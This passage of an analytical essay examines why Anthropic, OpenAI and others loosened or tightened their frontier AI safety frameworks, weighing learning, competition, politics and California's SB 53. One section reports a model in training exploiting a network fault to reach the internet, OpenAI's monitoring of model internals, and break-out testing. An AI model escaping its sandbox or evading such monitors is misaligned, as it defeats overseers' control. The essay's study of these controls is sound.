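They also record changes that are harder to explain as the result of learning. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without giving a reason, and they can only suggest that the company no longer thinks those risks are likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also removed the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, once a model reached that threshold, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

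Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was getting difficult to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. If the problem was that nobody can measure the thresholds, Anthropic made an odd choice about which one to keep, because two years of AI progress in one year is probably harder to observe than whether a model can do a junior employee's job. Anthropic has since rewritten the remaining threshold twice, so replacing the old ones did not end the ambiguity.

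Chris Painter, METR's policy director, came closer to endorsing Anthropic's account of the science. He told TIME, in comments quoted by Mowshowitz, that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He called this more evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. METR is well placed to judge this because its main work is measuring what models can do.

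Painter liked the emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. If no finding automatically stops development, the danger can grow gradually without any single moment raising an alarm. So he could agree that the old thresholds were hard to use and still worry about losing them. A company that can't measure a risk precisely might respond by being less strict or, equally, by leaving a wider margin of safety.

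### Promises that were bound to break

Mowshowitz blames Anthropic both for breaking its promises and for making promises it was always going to break. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable" and saying Anthropic should never have published it. If critics could see this in 2023, Anthropic can't easily claim in 2026 to have learned it from experience.

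Karnofsky replies that he always saw the original policy as a first version, and that first versions are usually bad. Had he known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable, he would have argued for something much less ambitious. He thinks companies will keep bad rules if people punish them for admitting mistakes. But he partly concedes the critics' point. He did doubt in 2023 that a company could protect its models from states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the requirement anyway because he thought the aim was worth agreeing on, expected companies to object to anything they couldn't do, and assumed people would work something out later.

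He was surprised that people came to see the policy as a set of hard promises that Anthropic would keep even if it acted alone. So on security, he learned more about how readers and colleagues would treat a written commitment than about the technology.

Mowshowitz also objects to Karnofsky's complaint about the angry reaction. No court enforces a voluntary promise, he argues, so public anger at a company that breaks its word is the only enforcement, and using that anger as a reason to make fewer promises removes it. Karnofsky answers that most of the policy's force inside Anthropic came from everyone knowing that the leadership had publicly declared a goal, and that missing such a goal would still be embarrassing. He wants revisions to be somewhat difficult, but less so than this one, which took a year.

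Habryka also complains that Anthropic employees assured him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company "to a mast", even when he was challenging them about other commitments. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic wrote that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, accused the critic of not having read the policy and quoted the pause commitment. Hubinger has since said that he was explaining the limits the policy set, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them.

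Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. But he says his own writing always relied on governments eventually adopting such rules, and always discussed escape clauses. METR's 2023 proposal included an escape clause. When others said that people had made career decisions because of the promise, he guessed this was partly true but was surprised at how few specific examples they gave. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself has been consistent.

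Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes more. He told critics that he and many colleagues had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He also offers perhaps the best version of the learning argument, which is that a voluntary policy lets a company try out a rule before anyone writes it into law. Anthropic found it extremely hard to set precise thresholds years in advance, so he thinks it is better that no legislature had copied them. Stein-Perlman had made a similar concession about safeguards when he reviewed version 2.0.

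This argument works for the thresholds and the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had tried to use, but less well for the pause. Karnofsky predicts that a company that paused alone would look deluded and only encourage its rivals, and he may be right. But there is no public record of Anthropic pausing alone under the old policy, so nothing suggests that it learned this by trying.

### Whether learning also tightens rules

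A company that revises its safety rules because of evidence should sometimes find that a rule was too weak. If its findings always support rules that are easier to follow, outsiders have good reason to doubt them.

Google DeepMind passes part of this test. Version 3.0 of its framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high. It also extended the rules on misalignment, the risk that a model works against the people in charge of it. But the same version removed the figure from the threshold for AI research. Adding a new kind of risk also puts little burden on a company until one of its models nears the threshold.

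OpenAI had done the opposite only months earlier, when it stopped testing for manipulation before releases. The two companies had much the same research available, so the evidence didn't determine either decision. Law may explain more, since the European Union's code of practice singles out four risks, including harmful manipulation, and OpenAI covered manipulation in the companion document it published for regulators in May 2026.

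OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a better test, because the company had unusually clear evidence that its precautions had failed. It described its first changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and attributed them to the break-in and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

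Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools, for example to run code. Afterwards, once a model was about as capable as the earlier model Sol, OpenAI required monitoring for all such tests and for all such training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

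The new system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If it flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm; otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company also isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and from each other, paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

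These precautions still had gaps. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the network settings and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. By 18 November, OpenAI was training frontier models with no live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. It was also testing the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

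All of this tightened OpenAI's practice, at considerable expense. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, but the framework seems not to have changed by the start of December. Most of it dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for the safety cases that it thinks companies should have to write before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it called fully rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star".

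OpenAI did revise another document, the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October it reorganised the text around five values, starting with faithfulness to what people intend, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new version. The Model Spec sets no thresholds for stopping development, so this wasn't a revision of OpenAI's safety framework.

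Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took a year to write, and OpenAI had been at work for less than four months, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI is reluctant to bind itself. But until OpenAI adds the new safeguards to its framework, it can relax them without publishing a revision that others can compare with the earlier version.

None of the trackers seems to have explained why OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework. The latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings predate the announcement. The claim that evidence caused the rewrite therefore rests on OpenAI's own statements, which are qualified. According to Axios, the company told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

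Journalists have suggested political pressure as a rival explanation for at least some of the later steps. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations, including METR, deep access to its models and research systems. California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had admitted political pressure forced it to act. In the statement quoted there, however, OpenAI wrote only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement that includes independent assessments of its safety controls. The lawsuit can't have prompted the August changes, which came before it, although the company was already under scrutiny.

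OpenAI's August decision also bears on Anthropic's case for dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is the same kind of ambiguity Anthropic describes. Despite this uncertainty, OpenAI kept a significant number of research projects on hold until they met a stricter security standard. It later wrote that its framework requires it to slow or stop work on systems it can't adequately safeguard.

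So an ambiguous threshold helped cause a costly delay, and OpenAI did not loosen the rule to avoid it. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He could reply that OpenAI's delays lasted only weeks and the company was waiting for safeguards it knew how to build. Anthropic had been in the same position with ASL-3. Neither company has yet faced a threshold whose safeguards would take years.

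## The case that politics and law dominate

Politics can loosen a safety framework in several ways, which commentators often treat as one. Governments may fail to act, so that a company stops expecting them to impose rules on everyone. A government may press a particular company to relax its framework. Or a new law may make it risky to put a firm promise in writing. Inaction should show up as a gradual loss of hope for regulation, pressure as a concession to whoever applied it, and legal risk as careful wording in the documents a court can enforce.

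### Waiting for Washington

Anthropic itself cited government inaction as one reason for the changes in version 3.0 of its safety policy, published in February 2026. It wrote that government policy had shifted "toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that discussions of safety had yet to gain real traction in Washington. The company had never expected to meet the hardest requirements alone, and without federal help it stopped promising to meet them.

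Some governments did act, which narrows the complaint. In the same announcement, Anthropic says its policy helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks the company broke its word, counts this as good news. But lawmakers copied the idea of a published framework and left out the rule that a company must stop if its safeguards aren't ready. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly found that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror the industry's existing practice became law.

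Outside analysts mostly accept Anthropic's description of the political climate. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, call the collective action problem real and largely agree with the company's justification. Gallagher writes that the old policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, not because they were wrong. She also reports that on 20 March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. Those recommendations support Anthropic's view of the political climate, but they came 24 days after version 3.0 and so can't have prompted the revision.

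Political inaction is a less convincing explanation for why Anthropic acted when it did. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he had stopped expecting sufficient regulation some time earlier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also recalls allowing for this outcome in 2023. He hoped lawmakers would treat voluntary practices as a floor for regulation if political will was strong, but thought those practices might be the best anyone could get if it was weak. By that reasoning, a voluntary rule is more valuable in a hostile political climate. He would presumably answer that this holds only for rules a company can carry out alone.

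Anthropic's requests to Congress also fit poorly with this explanation. In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, Anthropic said it wanted a federal law to include published frameworks, published test results, protection for whistleblowers, an exemption for smaller developers, and standards it described as "flexible, lightweight requirements". None of these would have required a rival to adopt a particular safeguard or to pause. Even if Congress had passed the whole proposal, Anthropic would still have faced the problem it gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment.

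Williams and Freund argue that if only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post accused him and Amodei of shirking responsibility on regulation. Max Tegmark told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A week after Anthropic's revision, he also saw signs that regulation might soon be possible, because worries about chatbots and children had united politicians who agree on little else.

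Anthropic later moved towards its critics, asking in June 2026 for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In its policy framework that month, the company also opposed any federal override of state law unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures, and it wanted courts to read even that override narrowly. These requests make it more believable that Anthropic wanted binding rules, although they came four months after it had loosened its own. They also have commercial uses, and The Next Web noted that Anthropic had used such positions before to distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight.

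Government inaction therefore makes more sense as a background condition than as a trigger. It helps explain why Anthropic thought it would be alone if it paused, but not why the company changed its policy when it did. The explanation would be stronger if Anthropic had been asking for a rule about pausing before it gave up its own.

### The Pentagon dispute

Version 3.0 appeared on 24 February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic lost the contract because it refused to allow autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department had labelled the company a supply chain risk by the following week, when Axios covered the policy change and the dispute together.

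Axios wrote only that the change to Anthropic's safety policy "comes amid" the dispute. It did not say that Anthropic loosened the policy to placate the government, though the timing could make readers suspect that.

The longer timeline counts against the suspicion, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the new approach for a year by then. A confrontation in late February could have affected the new policy's release date or presentation, but hardly its design.

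The content of the policy change fits this explanation even less well. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what it could do with Claude. The RSP covers other matters, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, speed up AI research or sabotage its successors. Dropping the pause commitment gave the Pentagon nothing it is known to have asked for, and Anthropic kept refusing what the Pentagon had asked for, so the change is hard to explain as an attempt to settle the dispute.

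Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's much longer explanation mentions the dispute. No tracker has offered evidence of a link beyond the timing. Gallagher explains version 3.0 without referring to the Pentagon, and Williams and Freund refer only to a difficult political environment. The Future of Life Institute lists the industry's turn to military work and its retreat from pause commitments as separate findings.

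A company under attack from its own government may become less willing to impose further burdens on itself, even if nobody asks it to change a particular document. This weaker claim is harder to rule out. Anthropic's board had to approve the new policy, so the approval date and the January drafts would help to test it.

Direct pressure can also work in the other direction. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The administration proposed no federal rules for safety frameworks, but it was willing to stop individual models. Its power to do so doesn't depend on what a company has promised, so a developer can face a halt even if it has no pause commitment.

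### What SB 53 made enforceable

Gallagher's legal explanation starts with what happens when a law requires a company to keep its promises, as SB 53 does for those in published frameworks. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it already followed, citing the RSP as its example. A reader might have expected the company to submit the RSP.

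Anthropic instead published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates it to 19 December, 13 days before the law took effect, and reports that no other major AI company had yet set out such a plan. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary. It makes the same distinction in its *Voluntary Commitments*.

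Gallagher concludes that Anthropic now has detailed commitments that aren't legally binding and a binding policy that is vague. She thinks an auditor would probably find that the company had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. She warns that if the most safety-conscious developer responds to the law by committing to as little as possible, the others will do the same.

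Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing evaluations in 2024 shows why a legal department might want a voluntary policy separate from the framework published under SB 53. Because the RSP was voluntary, Anthropic could report the lapse and adjust the rule. If a company missed a deadline in its SB 53 framework, the same delay could count as a violation. Stelling and colleagues note that fines can reach $1 million per violation and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The company could avoid the problem by writing that it "aims" to finish on time, or by leaving out the deadline.

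However, Gallagher also argues that the fine is too small to deter companies of this size, which weakens her account. Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion at the time, so the maximum fine would have equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. If the fine is too small to make a company follow its own framework, fear of the fine doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote a thin framework.

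Other kinds of exposure may matter more, since a finding that a company had broken a safety law would embarrass it and help anyone suing it. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators softened that provision as the bill progressed by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Both changes made it less legally risky to write a detailed framework, but Anthropic still chose to keep the RSP separate.

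### The same risk in both documents

Anthropic has written about weapons that can cause mass casualties in every version of its policy, which allows a direct comparison. The table compares the compliance framework with the version of the RSP in force when the framework appeared and the version that followed 67 days later.

| Risk | RSP v2.2 (voluntary) | Compliance framework (for SB 53) | RSP v3.0 (voluntary) |
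|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause | Tiers of danger, with no binding safeguards attached (Gallagher) | At least ASL-3 safeguards; no pause commitment |
| The same help with a nuclear or radiological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause | Covered | Not covered |

On biological weapons, the comparison supports Gallagher. Anthropic says the compliance framework "explains our approach to mitigations", which is not a promise of a result. Both versions of the RSP, including 3.0, contain a firmer commitment.

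The reverse is true of nuclear weapons. Anthropic removed them from the RSP in February, but the compliance framework covers both them and cyberattacks, which version 3.0 also leaves out. The law is the most likely reason. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks a framework must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company must therefore cover these weapons in its framework even if it drops them from its voluntary policy.

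OpenAI's companion document for regulators also covers manipulation, which its voluntary framework had played down. So "thinner" accurately describes the strength of the promises but is misleading about the range of dangers covered.

Anthropic also has a respectable reason for keeping two documents. It wrote that the RSP reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. If it had to submit the RSP itself, its lawyers would probably remove anything it wasn't certain of achieving, leaving the public with a less ambitious text. This argument is less persuasive because Anthropic dropped the RSP's central promise anyway, 54 days after the law took effect.

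SB 53 can't have started that revision, since Karnofsky was arguing for it months before Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law wouldn't have prevented the revision even if the RSP had been the compliance document, because companies may change their frameworks. But because the two documents were separate, Anthropic could drop the pause commitment without changing the text it had published for California. When it released the compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later it openly dropped the pause commitment, which the law had never covered.

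Anthropic appears to have updated the compliance framework soon afterwards. A copy of METR's policy list on Longterm Wiki has an entry for it dated March 2026. If that is a new version, comparing it with the December text would show whether the legal document changed in the same direction as the voluntary one.

### Up, down or apart

The best evidence that law improves safety frameworks comes from the Future of Life Institute. In its July 2026 index, the institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But it put this under a heading about frameworks with "weak teeth", because the documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

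The remark is about timing, and the institute doesn't test it. Models also became much more capable in the same months, which gave companies another reason to write more. One member of the review panel, Sneha Revanur, is also president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The observation may still be right, but she is not a neutral judge of whether such laws work.

Companies that didn't publish a full framework offer a rough check on this argument. The index recommends that four of its nine companies publish one: Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The Chinese companies answer mainly to different regulators, but Mistral is based in the EU and still came last. This suggests that approaching European deadlines aren't enough to make a company publish a full framework. Part of the reason may be that the EU's code requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU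 AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, so a regulator may hold a document that outside graders never see.

The EU code also sets specific criteria for managing risk that a framework must meet, whereas California's SB 53 leaves developers freer to decide how they implement their safety measures. An example framework that METR (2025) based mainly on the code shows that a document written for a regulator can be detailed. It includes tiers of risk, safeguards for each tier, a section on how effective the safeguards are, and estimates of when the company will reach higher tiers. METR warned that the example might not fully comply and wasn't necessarily its ideal.

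Law seems to have affected reporting more than it has affected thresholds. Williams and Freund praise the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0, but note in a footnote that the contents look broadly consistent with the quarterly reports required by California's SB 53 and with similar reports under the EU's code. California's legislators removed assessments of internally used models from what companies must make public, so only confidential summaries go to the state's emergency services office. Anthropic goes further by publishing, with redactions, its assessments of the internal models it considers significantly riskier than its public ones.

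There is also some evidence of downward pressure. When xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, the new framework borrowed terms from the EU's code. Regulators can catch a broken promise most easily when it is a number, and xAI had already broken this one once. But xAI hasn't said that it dropped the limit for legal reasons, and its recent models had met it comfortably. Stelling and colleagues found words such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including pausing, in most of the frameworks they studied. Much of that wording predates SB 53, so the law didn't create the practice, but it gives companies a new reason to continue it.

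These findings suggest a mixed effect more than a general strengthening or weakening of safety policies. The law now requires companies to cover more risks and has made their reporting more regular. But their firmest commitments on safeguards remain in voluntary documents, which they can weaken without changing what they have told a regulator. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, with partial support from OpenAI, so the pattern could reflect one cautious legal department. The RAISE Act will test this when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If other developers write separate documents for New York and then relax their older policies, that will support Gallagher's warning.

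Company frameworks also influence law. If lawmakers mostly require what companies already do, as Karnofsky and CSIS suggest, a company that loosens its voluntary policy may lower what the next law can require. Karnofsky considered this objection before publishing version 3.0. He wrote that regulators might conclude that companies' talk about safety meant little, or that they couldn't leave the problem to companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true and saw little value in hiding either.

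### Ball's defence of loose law

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who has advised the White House, defends SB 53 for not prescribing the details, a feature Gallagher dislikes. By her account, he argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead, and that leaving out the details arguably makes the law stronger.

Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold twice in 2026, which gives his argument some support. If California had written the February wording into a statute, developers would have spent the year complying with a definition that Anthropic itself had twice found inadequate.

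Gallagher grants that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she argues that companies write them badly when they must also obey them. She points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would set outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Nobody has yet built such a system, and private regulators who compete for business could have their own reasons to be lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to SB 53, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report that their models could help people build biological weapons.

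Ball's argument is about who should set thresholds and safeguards. It doesn't justify letting a company submit one policy to the state and follow another internally. A legislature could let developers set every threshold and still require them to submit the policy they actually use to decide whether to train and release a model. That would close the gap Gallagher describes without requiring politicians to define dangerous capabilities. It might also lead companies to put less in writing, since every sentence would carry legal risk.

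## Where the explanations part and what the evidence can separate

Of the nine observers below, only Gallagher and Marcus state a cause outright. The others hint at one, repeat the company's reasons, or name no cause.

| Observer | Driver named | How firmly | For which revisions | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher, Midas Project | Competition | Firmly | Anthropic v3.0 | Karnofsky's post, Kaplan's interview, a prediction from 2024 |
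| Gary Marcus | Competition | Firmly | OpenAI v2 | None offered |
| Future of Life Institute | Competition for weaker pause pledges; legal deadlines for fuller frameworks | By implication | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta; also xAI for fuller frameworks | Framework texts and reviewers' judgement |
| GovAI | Competition first, distorted incentives second | Passes on Anthropic's reasons and largely accepts them | Anthropic v3.0 | Policy texts, Karnofsky's post |
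| Chris Painter, METR | Evidence: methods for assessing risk lag behind the models | Describes what Anthropic believed | Anthropic v3.0 | His knowledge of the field |
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Release timing | As a suspicion, with innocent alternatives | Anthropic v2.2 | Dates and wording |
| SaferAI | None | – | Google DeepMind v3.0 and xAI's August 2025 framework, among others | Old and new wording side by side |
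| AI Lab Watch | None | – | Anthropic v2.0, OpenAI v2 | Wording |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None | – | None in particular | Comparison with risk management standards |

Greenblatt and Gallagher explain different edits, so they don't contradict each other. The disagreement is mostly about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Nobody in the table names politics as the main reason a policy was loosened. That explanation comes chiefly from Anthropic.

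### Rival cause or common background

The other three explanations all depend partly on competition. If Anthropic had no rivals, a pause of several years would still delay its income, but a less careful developer would not take the lead in the meantime, so the company could wait for better tests and security. It could also delay a launch by a month. The absence of a federal law would hardly matter, because there would be no other developer for it to bind.

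Williams and Freund, in their GovAI analysis, treat the collective action problem and the distorted incentives as separate justifications. But the two are connected, because a possible pause distorts a company's incentives most when other companies would not pause.

Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, a political science methods paper, argues that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social research, although the standard methods give explicit guidance only for those. She reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, a colonial standoff between Britain and France, without assuming that the explanations excluded each other. The same evidence led to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions. In Anthropic's case, evidence that the company learned something from its old policy need not count against competition as an explanation.

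However, constant competition can't explain why companies revised their policies when they did. Anthropic had rivals in September 2023, when it promised to pause, and OpenAI had them in August 2026, when it stopped some of its training. Gallagher addresses this by arguing that competitive pressure grows as the commercial stakes rise. This could be tested by checking whether revisions follow jumps in revenue or a narrowing lead. She cites OpenAI's $730 billion valuation and Anthropic's revenue, but only to show that SB 53's fines are too small to matter.

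One way to separate the explanations is to ask whether the company would have made each revision without rivals. Anthropic probably would have added the insider footnote to version 2.2 anyway, because strict protection against insiders slows research with or without competitors. It probably would not have made the version 3.0 revision, because the new text makes its promises to delay depend on where its rivals stand. Competition therefore looks like a direct cause of version 3.0 and at most a background condition for version 2.2.

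### Two readings of Karnofsky

Gallagher calls Karnofsky's account the most revealing explanation of why the system is failing. She reads the pressure he describes on test results as commercial, because crossing a threshold would have required a "commercially devastating" slowdown while competitors kept building.

That phrase is hers. Karnofsky blames the design of the rule.

Gallagher and Karnofsky could agree on every fact in the passage and still disagree about the remedy. If Gallagher is right, binding every developer to the same rule would relieve most of the pressure, because a company that paused would no longer fall behind. On Karnofsky's account, much of that pressure would remain, because staff would still be interpreting ambiguous results that could halt the company for years.

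Version 3.0 provides the opposite test, because it removed the halt while competition continued. If Karnofsky is right, findings about risk should become franker, like Anthropic's November statement on its AI research threshold. If Gallagher is right, commercial pressure should show up somewhere else, perhaps in how much of a risk report the public gets to see. McCandlish's admission that Anthropic had redacted a lot fits Gallagher's explanation, but companies also redact for security, and neither observation is strong evidence.

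The passage also doesn't prove enough to support Gallagher's argument. It documents a temptation, but doesn't show that anyone gave in to it or that it caused the revision. Karnofsky makes the link to the revision in the rest of the argument, about bad design, which Gallagher leaves out.

Karnofsky also doubts that the binding promise was worth as much as its defenders think. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that influencing the law "doesn't rely on commitments being ironclad". This may well be true, but the view also suits him because he led the rewrite.

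### Confession, excuse or neither

Kaplan's remark about competitors could be a confession, because it is unflattering, or an excuse, because it shifts some of the blame.

Anthropic also gave several reasons. Its announcement opens with what the company has learned about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings". The policy itself relies on the collective action problem, and Kaplan talked about competitors. These statements are compatible, but each observer can quote the one that suits them.

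Williams and Freund's agreement with the company supports the view that Anthropic had a good reason for the change. It doesn't show that Anthropic acted for that reason, because people often have a good reason to do something but do it for another.

Some parts of Karnofsky's account are more credible than others, so the whole should not be called a confession or an excuse. He admits that he doubted in 2023 whether a company could protect its models from states in time. He had little reason to invent this, since it does not make him look good. His statement that he began pushing for the new approach in February 2025 is more convenient, because it suggests that neither the 2026 launches nor the Pentagon dispute prompted the revision, and it cannot be checked against the public record. He is also married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in the company through her,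 which is a reason to want corroboration for the convenient parts.

### Whether Anthropic stands in for the rest

Gallagher sorts her cases into companies that evaded their rules, ignored them or changed them. Only Anthropic changed its rules, so the other three cases aren't evidence that competition makes companies rewrite their policies.

The Future of Life Institute covers more revisions, and the frameworks it summarises allow flexibility on different grounds. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to other developers' releases, but only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of the other developers. Meta may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve". xAI's August 2025 framework allowed a model's expected benefits to outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark.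 Competition explains OpenAI's clause well and might explain Meta's, but xAI's would make just as much sense for a company with no rivals.

Companies might also have similar clauses because one copied another. GovAI notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. A copied clause would not be a second, independent sign of competitive pressure. OpenAI's clause about competitors came after Anthropic's footnote, which is consistent with copying, but also with both companies reacting to the same competition.

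If other developers copy version 3.0's weaker commitments, as Williams and Freund fear, the cause will be just as hard to identify. A company might copy them to avoid a competitive disadvantage, or its policy staff might just be updating a document they had based on Anthropic's.

Anthropic's case dominates the discussion partly because the company discloses more. It keeps a dated change log, and its employees argue about the policy in public. The observers in the table cite no comparable inside account from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The evidence that competition caused a revision is therefore reasonably good for Anthropic and thin for the others, even if the same incentives apply to all of them.

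### Two tests from political science

Political scientists often have to explain a single event that they can't rerun. One method is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps tell one explanation from another.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain under consideration, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing one weakens it only modestly.

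Collier illustrates both with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer is found dead. Somebody drugged the stable boy with opium in his curried mutton. Only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged the curry, so a suspect from outside fails a hoop test. The trainer was also carrying a surgical knife, and how much that proves depends on what the investigator already knows about such knives. If they are extraordinary, the knife is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse. If they are merely unusual, it is what Collier calls a straw in the wind, which makes the theory more plausible without confirming it.

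Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the best candidate for both tests because so much about it is public. Collier insists that description comes before explanation, but there is disagreement even about how to describe this revision. GovAI notes that Karnofsky calls the old unilateral pause commitments "implied", while others think they were firmer. Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 footnote about careless rivals had already made every commitment conditional in principle.

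In their account, Anthropic changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if its rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies can lead to the same result when companies know what their rivals are doing, but they differ when no company knows, because Anthropic then stays where it started.

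Any explanation of version 3.0 therefore has to account for why Anthropic reversed the default instead of using the exemption it already had. The simplest version of the competition explanation fails this hoop test, because the footnote already covered the case in which careless rivals were racing ahead.

A better version passes, because the footnote was no help to a company that expected to reach a threshold first or couldn't see what its rivals were doing. The learning explanation also passes, because using the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk from its own models.

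A different hoop test applies to release timing and politics, because a cause has to come before its effect. If Karnofsky's date for the start of the rewrite is right, a 2026 launch and the Pentagon dispute both came too late to have caused it. But if the first draft turned out to be from January 2026, both explanations would be possible again.

Kaplan's remark is the obvious candidate for a smoking gun, but it is closer to a straw in the wind, meaning evidence that is suggestive but not decisive. It would settle the matter if executives blamed competitors only when competitors were the real reason, but they might also do so to avoid giving a less presentable one.

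The policy's text is stronger evidence. Version 3.0 includes an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". If unmeasurable thresholds had been the only problem, Anthropic could have changed the measurements or given the decision to someone outside the company, and it would have had no reason to include its rivals in the rule. The appendix is close to conclusive evidence that competition was one cause of the revision. Bad design could also have been a cause, and the appendix doesn't show whether Anthropic feared for its profits or feared careless rivals.

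Collier also describes a weaker test based on side effects. In the story, some sheep are lame because the trainer practised on them. Their lameness plays no part in the trainer's death, but it supports Holmes's theory of what he was planning. By this test, if Anthropic dropped promises only because competition made them too burdensome, it should have been willing to make easier ones. GovAI suggests two that it could have made with relatively little burden: minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals, and board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

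Their absence suggests that Anthropic wanted more freedom in general, which fits Karnofsky's distrust of rigid promises better than pressure from competitors. But the evidence is mild, because it did promise unconditionally to keep its ASL-3 safeguards.

### One witness counted three times

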